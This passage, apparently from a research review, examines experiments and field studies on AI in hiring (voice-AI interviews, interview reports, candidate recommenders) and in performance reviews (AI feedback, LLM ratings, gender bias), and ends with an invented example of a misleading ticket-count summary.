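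Professional confidence is a plausible cause. The interviewees trusted their own judgement of a case, and in Dell'Acqua's experiment the experienced recruiters overruled the perfect tool more often. In the American study, though, people with hiring experience responded to the advice much like everyone else.

The warnings are a weaker explanation than they seem. If they had put people off the generic tool, people given the fair tool should have followed its recommendations more, because they were reassured rather than warned. At most, any mention of discrimination may have made both groups wary of AI.

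Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so this ranking of causes is a judgement. A useful next experiment would give professional recruiters the American task, once with four equal candidates and once with a clear best candidate whom the tool rejects.

Until someone runs that experiment, an employer should ask which of the existing ones its reviewers resemble. A recruiter with hundreds of similar applications and a minute for each is closer to the American panel, and a biased tool's recommendations will probably determine many of the close decisions. A manager with strong views and a few very different candidates is closer to the Europeans and may ignore a tool's recommendations, whether good or bad.

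Ignoring a biased tool limits the damage. If a tool always preferred the man, and reviewers followed it in one case in ten and chose men and women equally often in the rest, men would get 55% of the places and women 45%. The impact ratio would be 0.82, just above the US warning line of 0.80. But the employer would gain almost nothing from a better tool if reviewers ignored it as often, and the reviewers' own preferences would decide most cases.

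To correct bias, people must treat biased advice differently from fair advice, and there is some evidence that they can. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which the AI favoured either German or Turkish candidates, and people relied on it less once they noticed the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Jussupow and others in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased tool. But they also cite research in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional intuition, and a reviewer who shares a tool's bias will find its advice convincing for the same reason.

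Professional recruiters with real vacancies may do better than either experiment suggests. At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found a qualification-adjusted impact ratio between men and women of at most 0.699 for the recommender's lists and 0.791 for the candidates recruiters chose from those lists. The recruiters' choices partly corrected the imbalance, but the data come from records of ordinary work rather than a controlled test.

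## Field studies of AI in real hiring

Field studies follow real applicants, who, unlike participants in a laboratory experiment, can abandon an application, turn down an offer or quit after three weeks. The recruiters have their usual workload and their usual reasons to care about the result. At Jobindex, recruiters decided for themselves when to look at the AI's list. Other researchers have randomly assigned real applicants to AI or human treatment, which makes it easier to tell what the AI changed.

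### 70,000 applications and an AI interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, run in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that finds call-centre staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, it randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

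A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The AI and the recruiters worked from the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The AI introduced itself as an AI and said that a human recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. Finally, a recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

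PSG's own recruiters were sceptical. In a survey, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, and 48% predicted that fewer of the people it interviewed would stay in the job. The results went the other way:

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
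| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more new starters and eight more people still in work a month later. In the latest version of their paper, revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) keep the 12% figure and add that the people hired were no less productive.

AI interviews led to more people starting work, but those who started were no more likely to stay. After a month, 82% of starters were still there in both groups (626 of 763 after human interviews, 2,172 of 2,653 after AI ones). In the 2025 paper, the 6% gain in retention applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up for work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, instead applies the 6% to people who accepted an offer and started.

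PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. The company that makes the voice agent is unnamed. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as PSG's chief AI economist.

### Why more applicants got offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the AI's advantage to the better information it collected. In the transcripts, its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did this in about 7%. The 2026 version calls the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that every applicant gets much the same interview but the follow-up questions still depend on the applicant's answers. Structured interviews are meant to work this way, but the human recruiters often drifted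 from their guide.

The gain may also have come from separating the interview from the decision. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also made the decision about that applicant, whereas with the AI they judged an interview they hadn't conducted. People may be stricter, or more tired, after conducting an interview themselves. Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks than their own (2.01 against 1.90 out of 3), even though those applicants did slightly worse on the English test. An experiment without AI, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would show how much of the gain comes from separating the two jobs.

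Recruiters also trusted the AI's interviews less. An interview mark one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about nine percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview, but by only about four when the AI had. Adjusting for the recruiter, the vacancy and similar differences changed these figures to ten and seven. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test. This is a sensible way to treat evidence from an unfamiliar source, and it differs from both the copying and the stubbornness in the laboratory experiments. The AI did not recommend anyone, so recruiters had nothing to copy or override.

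Hiring took longer with the AI. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median time from application to first day was 22 days with the AI and 19 without. The AI reached these applicants sooner (a median of 0.32 days after they applied, against 0.51), but an offer then took 6.69 days instead of 2.58. These figures measure elapsed time, so they don't show whether recruiters spent longer on each review. The most likely cause of the delay is a queue, because an AI can hold interviews all night but recruiters can't keep reviewing them. Employers will be tempted to shorten the queue by reviewing less carefully, and the experiment gives no reason to think its results would hold if they did.

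The savings are uncertain too. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country and an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set the system up. The AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price, but never at the highest. The estimate leaves out any extra time recruiters need to review an interview they did not conduct.

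### Applicants who chose the AI, and applicants who left

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those applying remotely and 69% among those who came to a recruitment office. The applicants had a job at stake, so this is better evidence than an opinion poll, but their choices reflect more than a liking for AI, because the AI was available immediately. The AI also called anyone who did not answer the invitation and explained how it worked before asking whom they preferred.

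Applicants who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a person (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English, and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills). An employer that offers this choice therefore learns something about applicants from what they choose. Recruiters at PSG's offices knew which option each applicant had chosen and could have held that choice against them.

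In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine, and in another 7% the system failed. Applicants who were surveyed rated the AI and human interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. However, only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and people who had hung up on the AI may have been less likely to respond.

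American applicants for technology jobs were much less likely to continue when asked for a recorded interview, in which the candidate answers questions on a website with nobody at the other end. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real vacancies for programmers, web designers and content creators in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. Roughly 85% continued when there was no interview, compared with 68% when it was live and 40% when it was recorded, which are relative drops of 20% and 53%. The live group's figure is the least precise because the group had only 94 people.

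Recorded interviews also put off the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. Avery and colleagues looked for the reason in a separate experiment with more than 600 people interested in such jobs. Participants assumed that an employer would invite more candidates to a recorded interview than to a live one, so they thought their own chances were worse. They also considered the recorded process less fair.

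Their first assumption is reasonable. An employer can offer only as many live interviews as its recruiters have time for, so an invitation to one is a sign of interest. An invitation to an online AI interview is a weaker sign because it requires almost nothing from the employer.

Telling jobseekers that AI was used can discourage them from participating. In the field experiment *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, some of the 4,562 jobseekers were told that AI had matched them to a job, some were told that a person had, and the rest were told neither. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told about the AI.

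The Philippine result can still be right for PSG. Its applicants had to do an interview either way, and the AI interview was a conversation that took 20 minutes at most. An employer whose applicants have other options, and who would be adding an interview rather than replacing one, should expect results closer to the American figures. It should also count the applicants who drop out. If it checks only the scores for bias, it will miss a format that drives women away, because the women who left have no scores.

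### What a report on the interview adds to a résumé

The AI at PSG passed along its conversation with the candidate, while other products also rate the candidate. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested one of these in two experiments, reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, a revised version of a paper first called *Better Together*. The recruitment platform micro1 supplied the tool and the setting, and two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

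The AI interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task. Recruiters then get a report that rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. The report also links to the video and transcript, but recruiters typically don't open them.

Aka and colleagues randomly split the 1,108 candidates who completed the interview for four technology jobs into two halves. For one half, recruiters saw résumés and a score based on keywords. For the other half, they also saw the AI's report. The recruiters picked 140 finalists for an interview with a hiring manager who knew nothing about the experiment, and 108 attended. If absentees count as failures, 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1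 to 34 points.

In the other experiment, the AI interview was part of ordinary hiring for a junior web developer job that drew 34,493 applicants. Of these, 74% were invited to the AI interview before a recruiter looked at their application. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group. In the group with AI interviews, 19 finalists passed the final interview, compared with 12 in the group without them. This difference of seven people is the 20-point gap for which the study is best known. Shuffling the 70 finalists between the two groups at random produces a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. After adjustment for the finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics, the gap grows to 26 points and chance becomes a less likely explanation (p = 0.03).

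The report probably helps, since both experiments found an effect in the same direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Each recruiter in the four-job experiment saw only one kind of file, so some of the difference may come from one group having better recruiters. For the junior developer job, the group with AI interviews was also nearly three times as large as the other, and it is easier to find 35 strong people in a larger group. Aka and colleagues estimate that this difference in group size could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

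It is clearer how the report helps. It gave recruiters information they could not have got from résumés, however carefully they read them. About 21% of those who completed the interview for the developer job had listed a required skill on their résumé that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who checked 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills, and the AI had given the higher rating in all seven disagreements. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, by contrast, the recruiters had the same kind of information as their tool.

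The AI's report helps more when the employer knows less about the candidate. Aka and colleagues used records of 4,372 past candidates to predict who would pass the final interview. For junior candidates, predictions based on the résumé and other standard information ranked someone who passed above someone who failed 62% of the time. Adding the AI's report raised this to 79%. For more senior roles, it rose only from 78% to 86%, because experienced people have a record to judge.

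Applicants bear most of the burden. Three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview for the developer job did not complete it. The 6,403 who completed it spent at least 3,200 hours in total, or more than 90 hours for each of the 35 places in the final round. An employer paying staff to hold those interviews would not have offered so many.

### AI and recruiters score the same answers

Avery and colleagues also compared the scores that professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently gave the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The interview platform that took part had over 60% of the Fortune 100 as customers. A year later, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn to see whether they had found a job and how senior it was. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting these outcomes as the recruiters' scores or measures based on the CV.

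The AI also gave women and underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher scores than the recruiters did. A shortlist based on its scores would raise the share of women by over ten percentage points and the share of minority applicants by over seven. This partly offsets the harm from the recorded format, but only for applicants who completed the interview.

Avery and colleagues found three habits that made the recruiters' scores less useful:

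- Their marks, and how well those marks predicted anything, changed over the working day.
- They let the first answer colour their view of the rest, and marked later answers much like it.
- They bunched their marks together, which hid the differences between strong and weak candidates.

The AI's marks were stable through the day, and they were more independent from one question to the next and more spread out than the human marks. The weaknesses in the human marks are ordinary effects of marking hundreds of similar answers and don't involve prejudice or deference to a machine. A recruiter reviewing an AI's output would presumably have the same weaknesses.

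The study's weak point is that it measures success by whether applicants had a good job somewhere a year later, not by how well they performed in the job they applied for. Getting a good job also depends on the judgement of other employers, and many large employers use AI to assess interviews. If their tools favour the same way of speaking, the scores would predict success partly because similar tools helped to produce it. Avery and colleagues prefer the explanation that the AI picks up soft skills that recruiters miss. Both explanations could be true, and data on job performance would help to separate them.

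Even so, the researchers could use LinkedIn to follow applicants whether or not anyone had shortlisted them, which an employer's own records don't allow. The comparison therefore includes people whom a recruiter or the AI would have turned down.

### Searching with and without the AI's list

The Jobindex records concern an earlier step, finding candidates who have not applied. For 21,695 vacancies, recruiters there skipped the AI's list and searched the CV database themselves. For another 37,070, they looked at the list first and then searched for more candidates. Kaya and Bogers compared the results by gender. Kaya works for Jobindex, which runs the recommender and supplied the data.

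The table gives women's selection rate divided by men's at each stage:

| Candidates | AI's top picks alone | Recruiter's search alone | AI list, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | – | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Opened | – | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.854 |

The figure for the AI alone is hypothetical. It shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted as many people as the recruiters did, starting from the top of the list. The recruiters reached more women than this in both kinds of search.

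These conditional demographic parity figures are conditioned only on the CV being online, not on qualifications, as the name might suggest. A month with many vacancies for electricians and few for nurses would therefore lower the ratio even if nobody favoured men. The mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation, because Kaya and Bogers also compared candidates within 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted women less often than men in 85% of them. Even in childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, men's share of contacts was larger than their share of CVs.

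In both kinds of search, the ratio is higher among the candidates recruiters contacted than among those they only saw. Kaya and Bogers conclude that more deliberation leads to fairer choices. The figures fit that conclusion, but they did not vary how long recruiters spent on each candidate. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, so comparing those periods with quiet ones would be a better test.

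The evidence that AI and human search together beat human search alone is weaker. Kaya and Bogers give the gap as 0.063 in their text, but their averages for contacted candidates differ by only 0.041. More importantly, recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked to fill. The AI ranked candidates for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter ignored its list. Its top picks scored 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 overall, which implies about 0.68 where they didn't. The AI's own picks therefore scored about 0.03 higher on the vacancies where recruiters used the list, before any recruiter had chosen from them. Most of the 0.041 could come from this difference between vacancies rather than from seeing the list.

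The case for keeping recruiters involved at Jobindex doesn't depend on that claim, because even their picks from the AI's list were more balanced than the AI's own top picks. But the data only cover which candidates were messaged, so they don't show who was hired.

### Managers who overruled a job test

Recruiters who depart from a tool's ranking may make a list fairer and still choose worse employees. The classic evidence predates language models. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li, studied managers who could overrule the ranking from a job test. Managers who overruled it more often hired people who stayed for less time. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, these hires left sooner than those the test would have selected.

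If managers had mostly overruled the test because of information it lacked, such as a reference or an impressive conversation, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Many managers, like the professionals in the European experiment, seem to have acted on overconfidence or personal taste instead. Employers want more than a long stay, and a manager might knowingly pick a more talented person who will move on. That choice is harder to defend in jobs with high turnover, where replacing people is a large expense.

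Aka and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cowgill (2020), in which a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers did and picked more people with unconventional backgrounds for interviews. Together with Avery's results, this is fairly strong evidence that a well-tested tool can score standard material better than recruiters can, though it doesn't show that every tool on the market can.

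### Collecting information and deciding

The four recent studies gave AI different jobs, so their results do not all support the same use of it:

| Study | What the AI did | What people did | Outcome measured | Source of tool or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Held interviews | Reviewed them and decided on offers | Offers, starts, a month in the job | PSG; unnamed AI vendor |
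| Aka and colleagues | Held and rated interviews | Chose finalists, then interviewed them | Passing the final interview | micro1 |
| Avery and colleagues | Scored recorded answers | Scored the same answers separately | Employment a year later | Large commercial interview platform |
| Kaya and Bogers | Listed candidates | Chose whom to contact | Women and men contacted | Jobindex |

PSG's arrangement is the clearest case of AI collecting information without making the hiring decision. The AI asked the questions, and the recruiter received the full recording and transcript along with the results of a separate test. If a call failed, the recruiter could see that the transcript was incomplete and could check the recording for a good answer that had been cut short. The AI's questions still influenced the outcome, but the recruiter had more information to review than a human interviewer usually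 provided.

micro1's platform both collected information about applicants and largely decided which ones recruiters considered. It marked candidates as having passed if their ratings for skills, experience and honest test-taking reached fixed thresholds. Of the 25,536 applicants in the AI group for the developer job, 287 passed. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, but they concentrated on people who had completed and passed the AI interview, so the label effectively ruled out nearly 99% of applicants before a recruiter made a choice. The hiring manager's interview was a check on the 35 people who reached it, but it could not catch cases where the AI had wrongly failed someone. The independent developer found no such errors, but worked from transcripts and so could not have noticed answers that the software had transcribed incorrectly.

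None of these studies measures long-term performance. A month is a short time even in a call centre, and Aka and colleagues have no data on job performance. The experiments cover entry-level customer service, junior programming and a few other technology jobs. According to Chicago Booth's summary, Jabarian thinks that voice AI in its present form is best suited to structured roles with many applicants. None of the experiments tests an AI interview for a head nurse or a finance director, where there may be five candidates and the questions depend on what each has done.

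These studies also don't show that AI should make the final choice. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 works on recruitment AI and found none showing that AI could make that choice safely. PSG's experiment could not show this because a recruiter decided every case. In a proper test, recruiters and an AI would decide independently from the same interviews. The employer would then hire some candidates only the recruiters chose and some only the AI chose, and compare how they had done after a year.

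## Experiments and surveys on AI in performance reviews

Unlike a recruiter, a manager writing a performance review has watched the person work for months. This should make it easier to catch an AI's mistakes, because the manager can compare its output with what they remember. But managers' memories are incomplete, and a manager with 15 staff did not see most of their work, while the software may have a record of every working day.

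That record comes from monitoring. *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for* (Dunham, 2026) describes review tools that collect data from the messaging service Slack, project trackers and goal-tracking systems. Employees have little say over what such tools collect, unlike applicants, who choose what to put in a résumé. The American bank JPMorgan Chase tracks how often its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists use AI. Its systems label some of them "light users" and others "heavy users", which may influence their reviews (AI News, *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work*, 2026).

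A bad review also does damage for longer than a bad interview, because it can still affect someone's pay or lead to them losing their job years later. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, points out in Bloomberg Law's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025) that if the review is flawed, every later decision based on it is flawed too.

Managers can use AI to summarise records of someone's work, draft feedback, propose a rating, or flag people for promotion or dismissal. Researchers have tested AI feedback and ratings, mostly on simple tasks, but have hardly tested summaries or flags.

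### How many managers use AI for reviews

The broadest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Germany's labour ministry supports the programme behind it. The full results appeared in February 2025 in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), so the answers are at least that old. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, and the share with evaluation tools in particular:

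| Country | Any such tool | Evaluation tools |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 11% |

These tools don't have to involve AI. Sales leaderboards and programs that record working hours both count. This is how 78% of German managers could report having at least one tool, when Bitkom later found that only 12% of German firms used AI to assess performance. Across all six countries, more firms had software for rewarding good work (23%) than for penalizing poor work (14%).

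Managers generally liked the tools, and 60% thought their decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern. It was unclear to 28% who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic, which makes proper human review impossible. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response, adds that 63% of firms claimed to consult workers about the tools but mostly consulted managers.

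A more recent survey, by the company Headway, asked 1,000 managers about AI specifically. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported in October 2026 that 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. In a similar survey a year earlier, 41% had used it to draft or revise a review. The newer question is at least as broad, so its wording doesn't explain the drop, but a different mix of managers could.

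Surveys of employers probably miss some use of AI to write reviews. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) observes that AI-written reviews already exist whether or not employers approve. AI drafting appeals to managers because few of them enjoy writing reviews. Boston Consulting Group estimates that it also cuts writing time by up to 40%, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

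### What two employers allow

JPMorgan lets employees use its in-house language models to write year-end reviews. In its guidance, the bank calls AI a "starting point" and makes employees responsible for what they submit, according to a Financial Times report cited in Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*. Bloomberg Law reports that managers may not use AI to assign performance scores or decide promotions. The bank does not intend it for pay decisions either.

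The University of North Carolina at Charlotte has similar rules for its managers. Its *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026) tells them not to rely on AI for ratings or decisions, not to let it inflate someone's performance, and not to paste AI-generated text without checking that it matches what the person did. They must also leave out confidential details and keep their prompts general.

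Both employers allow AI to supply the wording of a review but not the rating. In practice the two are hard to separate. If a chatbot's draft describes someone as "consistently exceeding expectations", the manager will struggle to give that person a 3 out of 5, even though the draft included no rating.

The university's rule on confidential details protects employees' privacy but makes the draft less useful. A model given only the information that an employee is a reliable administrator will write a paragraph that could describe any reliable administrator, and may include an invented example. The manager then has to supply all the evidence, which is the hard part of writing a review.

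### AI feedback at a call centre

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on AI feedback, which predates today's chatbots. The subjects were 265 new employees of a large Asian financial company who phoned customers to collect overdue loan payments. Each made 100 calls a day for a month and received a daily email that pointed out mistakes in five calls sampled from the previous day and suggested better wording.

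The company randomly varied two things. Either an AI system or an experienced manager produced the feedback, and the email named either AI or a manager as its source. About half of the employees therefore read a false name. The table shows the average amount each group collected per day in local currency, calculated from the paper's averages:

| Who produced the feedback | Email named a manager | Email named AI |
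|---|---|---|
| A manager | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI | 11,882 | 11,212 |

Overall, employees collected 12.9% more with AI feedback than with managers' feedback, and 5.4% less when the email named AI as the source. An employer that tells the truth gets both effects. The honest comparison is between AI feedback under its own name and managers' feedback under theirs:

11,212 ÷ 10,489 = 1.07

So the gain is about 7%, roughly half of what the company could get by lying to its staff.

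The AI's feedback was more thorough. Its emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and made nearly two suggestions per mistake, compared with 1.2. The managers each had about 110 calls to review per day, or little more than four minutes per call in an eight-hour day. This was their usual workload, so the comparison reflects the company's normal conditions, but managers with more time might have found more mistakes.

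Telling employees that the feedback came from AI seems to have done harm because they trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI. Tong and colleagues found that the effect was weaker among employees who had been at the company longer, and they suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices. But the experiment included no veterans, since everyone was still on probation and had been there one to seven months.

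The experiment is good evidence for AI coaching on a narrow, fully recorded task, but much weaker evidence for AI appraisal, because employees could treat the feedback as training. The emails contained no rating, and the HR department kept all decisions on promotion and dismissal.

### How employees react to the label

A newer experiment kept the feedback identical and varied only what employees knew about its source. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 employed people in Hungary to imagine getting a review from a supervisor. It praised them for meeting deadlines and asked them to pay more attention to joint discussions. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

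| Reaction | Manager alone | Manager wrote, AI refined | AI wrote, manager approved | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Would ask the supervisor for help | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Effect on motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Effect on relationship with supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |

On the two "effect" questions, 4 is the midpoint between harm and benefit. Feedback from AI alone scored below 4 on both, even though the words were the same. Feedback that the manager wrote and AI refined scored about the same as feedback from the manager alone. An AI draft that the manager approved scored somewhat lower, but the groups were too small to tell whether the two versions combining manager and AI really differed.

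The gaps are probably larger than they would be at work, because participants were reacting to an imaginary supervisor and knew little about that supervisor besides the label. In Tong's experiment, where people did real work, the label reduced collections by only 5.4%. On the other hand, only 64% of the Hungarian participants correctly identified the source when asked, and the differences were larger among those who did. Marót and colleagues also recruited through social media and their own contacts, so the sample may not be typical even of Hungary.

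*Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (Jebaratnam, 2026) summarises a review of nine studies from 2019 to 2025. AI evaluation systems were generally more consistent and predicted performance better, but employees did not automatically consider them fairer. Perceived fairness depended more on whether employees could understand and question the result, whether the data was relevant to the job, and whether they had a say in how the employer introduced the system.

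Jebaratnam gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much each of these matters. Perceived fairness is also a limited goal, because a clear explanation and a friendly consultation could persuade employees to accept a system that does a poor job of rating them. Employees may also distrust a system that does the job well.

### Ratings with and without an objective standard

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested whether a language model makes the same mistakes as managers when it proposes a rating. In most companies, managers rarely use the bottom of a five-point scale. They give many staff the middle rating, and they give far more high ratings than low ones. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate people in three settings, from the most subjective to the most objective.

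First the model rated the chief executives of about 500 large American companies for their performance in 2024. About 60% got a 3, "meets expectations", and almost nobody got a 1. The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth, about 100 people. It gave a 1 to only one person (0.2%). When it rated five executives at a time, it gave a 1 to four people (0.8%).

Next, the model rated job applications that another copy of it had written at five levels of quality. It was still too generous, but it was more accurate when it compared several applications. On the ordinary scale, its average error fell from 0.75 points when it rated them singly to 0.51 in groups of five. This test is easier than rating real applications, because a model may recognise the signs of quality that its copy used.

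The third test had a right answer. In an earlier experiment, online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages, and human raters had estimated each worker's overall score after seeing the result of just one page. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information. Its ratings almost exactly followed a formula:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × score on the page

For a worker who got 30% of the page right, this gives 36. One page is weak evidence, so the best estimate lies between the worker's 30% and the 42.5% that the average worker got right overall. The model's ratings were very close to the best that anyone could make from this information.

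Without a bonus at stake, the human raters would on average have given the same worker 35.5, which is almost as good. But individual raters gave widely different ratings on the same evidence. The page score explained 99% of the variation in the model's ratings and 27% in the human ratings. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, human raters added almost ten points, worth about 19 cents to the worker, while the model added none. The model's average error was about nine points smaller than the human raters' without a bonus and nearly 13 points smaller with one.

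The model did very well, but on a task that hardly needs one, since an employer with a random sample of someone's work and the average for everyone else can use the formula in a spreadsheet. Most managers have to rate qualities like judgement and reliability, which have no agreed measure. The model was about as lenient as managers are when rating these, so a manager learns very little if it proposes a 3.

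An older study, *From Text to Insight*, found that GPT-4's ratings of knowledge work were comparable to human ratings and more consistent. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, for example if a model always overrates long reports.

### Managers are biased too

Much of the argument for AI in performance reviews is that managers do them badly. In Rilke and Sliwka's third test, the human raters disagreed even though they had a simple task, clear figures and no history with the worker. A manager who likes one employee and dreads a difficult conversation with another has more reasons to be inconsistent.

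Gender and race also influence what managers write. HR Brew's *Race and gender stereotypes permeate in performance reviews, study finds* (2024) reports on an analysis of 23,000 reviews and a survey of 450 workers, both by Textio, an HR technology company. In the survey, 78% of women said that a review had called them emotional, compared with 11% of men, and 56% of women said that a review had called them "unlikeable", compared with 16% of men. The survey relies on workers' memories of their reviews, and Textio has a commercial interest in the problem, but the differences are very large.

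Biased feedback can also be too kind. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback* describes research in which women tended to get more inflated praise than men. The two findings are compatible, because a review can praise a woman's work vaguely and criticise her personality, and neither helps her learn what to improve.

Feedback written by language models shows some of the same patterns. Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* reports that when a prompt called an employee ambitious without giving a gender, ChatGPT wrote "he" 20% of the time, "she" 10% of the time and gender-neutral feedback otherwise. The employee's job had a stronger effect on the pronoun than the trait did. In another test, Textio found that feedback about people with typically female names was more likely to include negative comments on personality. Asking ChatGPT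 to make feedback less biased mainly made it more formal.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found a related pattern in feedback to students. Models responded only slightly to an explicit statement of gender but more to indirect cues, and cues associated with men drew more abstract and academic language. Managers who delete names and pronouns from their notes may not have solved the problem, because the rest of the notes can still contain indirect cues.

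None of this shows whether AI feedback is more or less biased than managers' feedback. To find out, researchers would need to give AI systems and managers the same records and vary the employee's gender or race. Tests that vary race are especially scarce.

Matt Scherer, who works on workers' rights at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Bloomberg Law that machines can't distinguish fair criticism from unfair criticism, or even identify what is relevant. That may underrate current models, which can often identify irrelevant remarks in a text. But if a colleague complained about an employee a week after the two competed for the same promotion, a model can't take that timing into account unless someone includes it in the input.

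Hicks worries that a company's rating tool that marks down part-time staff would harm every part-timer, while a manager who does so harms only one team. But the tool's bias is easier to find. The company can run the same records through it twice, changing only the contracted hours, whereas a manager given the same test would remember the first version.

### Leila's year in tickets

Consider an invented example. Leila works on a technical support team, and her manager's review tool counts the tickets she closes (each ticket is a customer's problem) and the messages she sends. In December it produces this summary:

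> Leila closed 306 tickets this year, 36% fewer than the team average of 480. Her output declined in the second half, and she sent fewer messages than most colleagues. She would benefit from a stronger focus on productivity. Proposed rating: 2 out of 5.

The figures are right. But Leila was on leave for two months, then helped to train two new colleagues, and in September moved to a role in which she spends half her time fixing faults that keep generating tickets. With the leave records, the rota and the date of the new role, her manager can work out how much time she had for tickets:

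| Period | Leila's work | Time for tickets | Tickets closed | Equivalent full months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | Tickets | 100% | 168 | 4.0 |
| May–June | On leave | 0% | 0 | 0.0 |
| July–August | Tickets and mentoring | 80% | 66 | 1.6 |
| September–December | Tickets and fixing faults | 50% | 72 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | | **306** | **7.6** |

306 ÷ 7.6 = 40 tickets a month

The team average of 480 tickets a year is also 40 a month, so Leila closed tickets at a normal rate and the 2 has no basis.

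The corrected figure still leaves out the rest of Leila's work. When she sat with a new colleague to talk through a problem, no message recorded it, and the ticket probably went to the colleague's total. When she fixed a recurring fault, she prevented future tickets, which don't appear in anyone's count. The manager has to ask the new colleagues what they learned from her and look up how often the old faults came back. She may deserve a 4 if the colleagues learned a lot and the faults rarely returned, but even a 3 may be generous if they learned little and the faults kept coming back.

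A manager can also use context to justify favouring someone. The 80% is an estimate, and a manager who likes Leila could put it at 60%, which would raise her rate to more than 42. The team average also includes other people's leave and side projects. If the manager corrects the figures only for employees who come to mind, those who complain most will benefit most. It is fairer to check everyone's leave, hours and duties before comparing employees.

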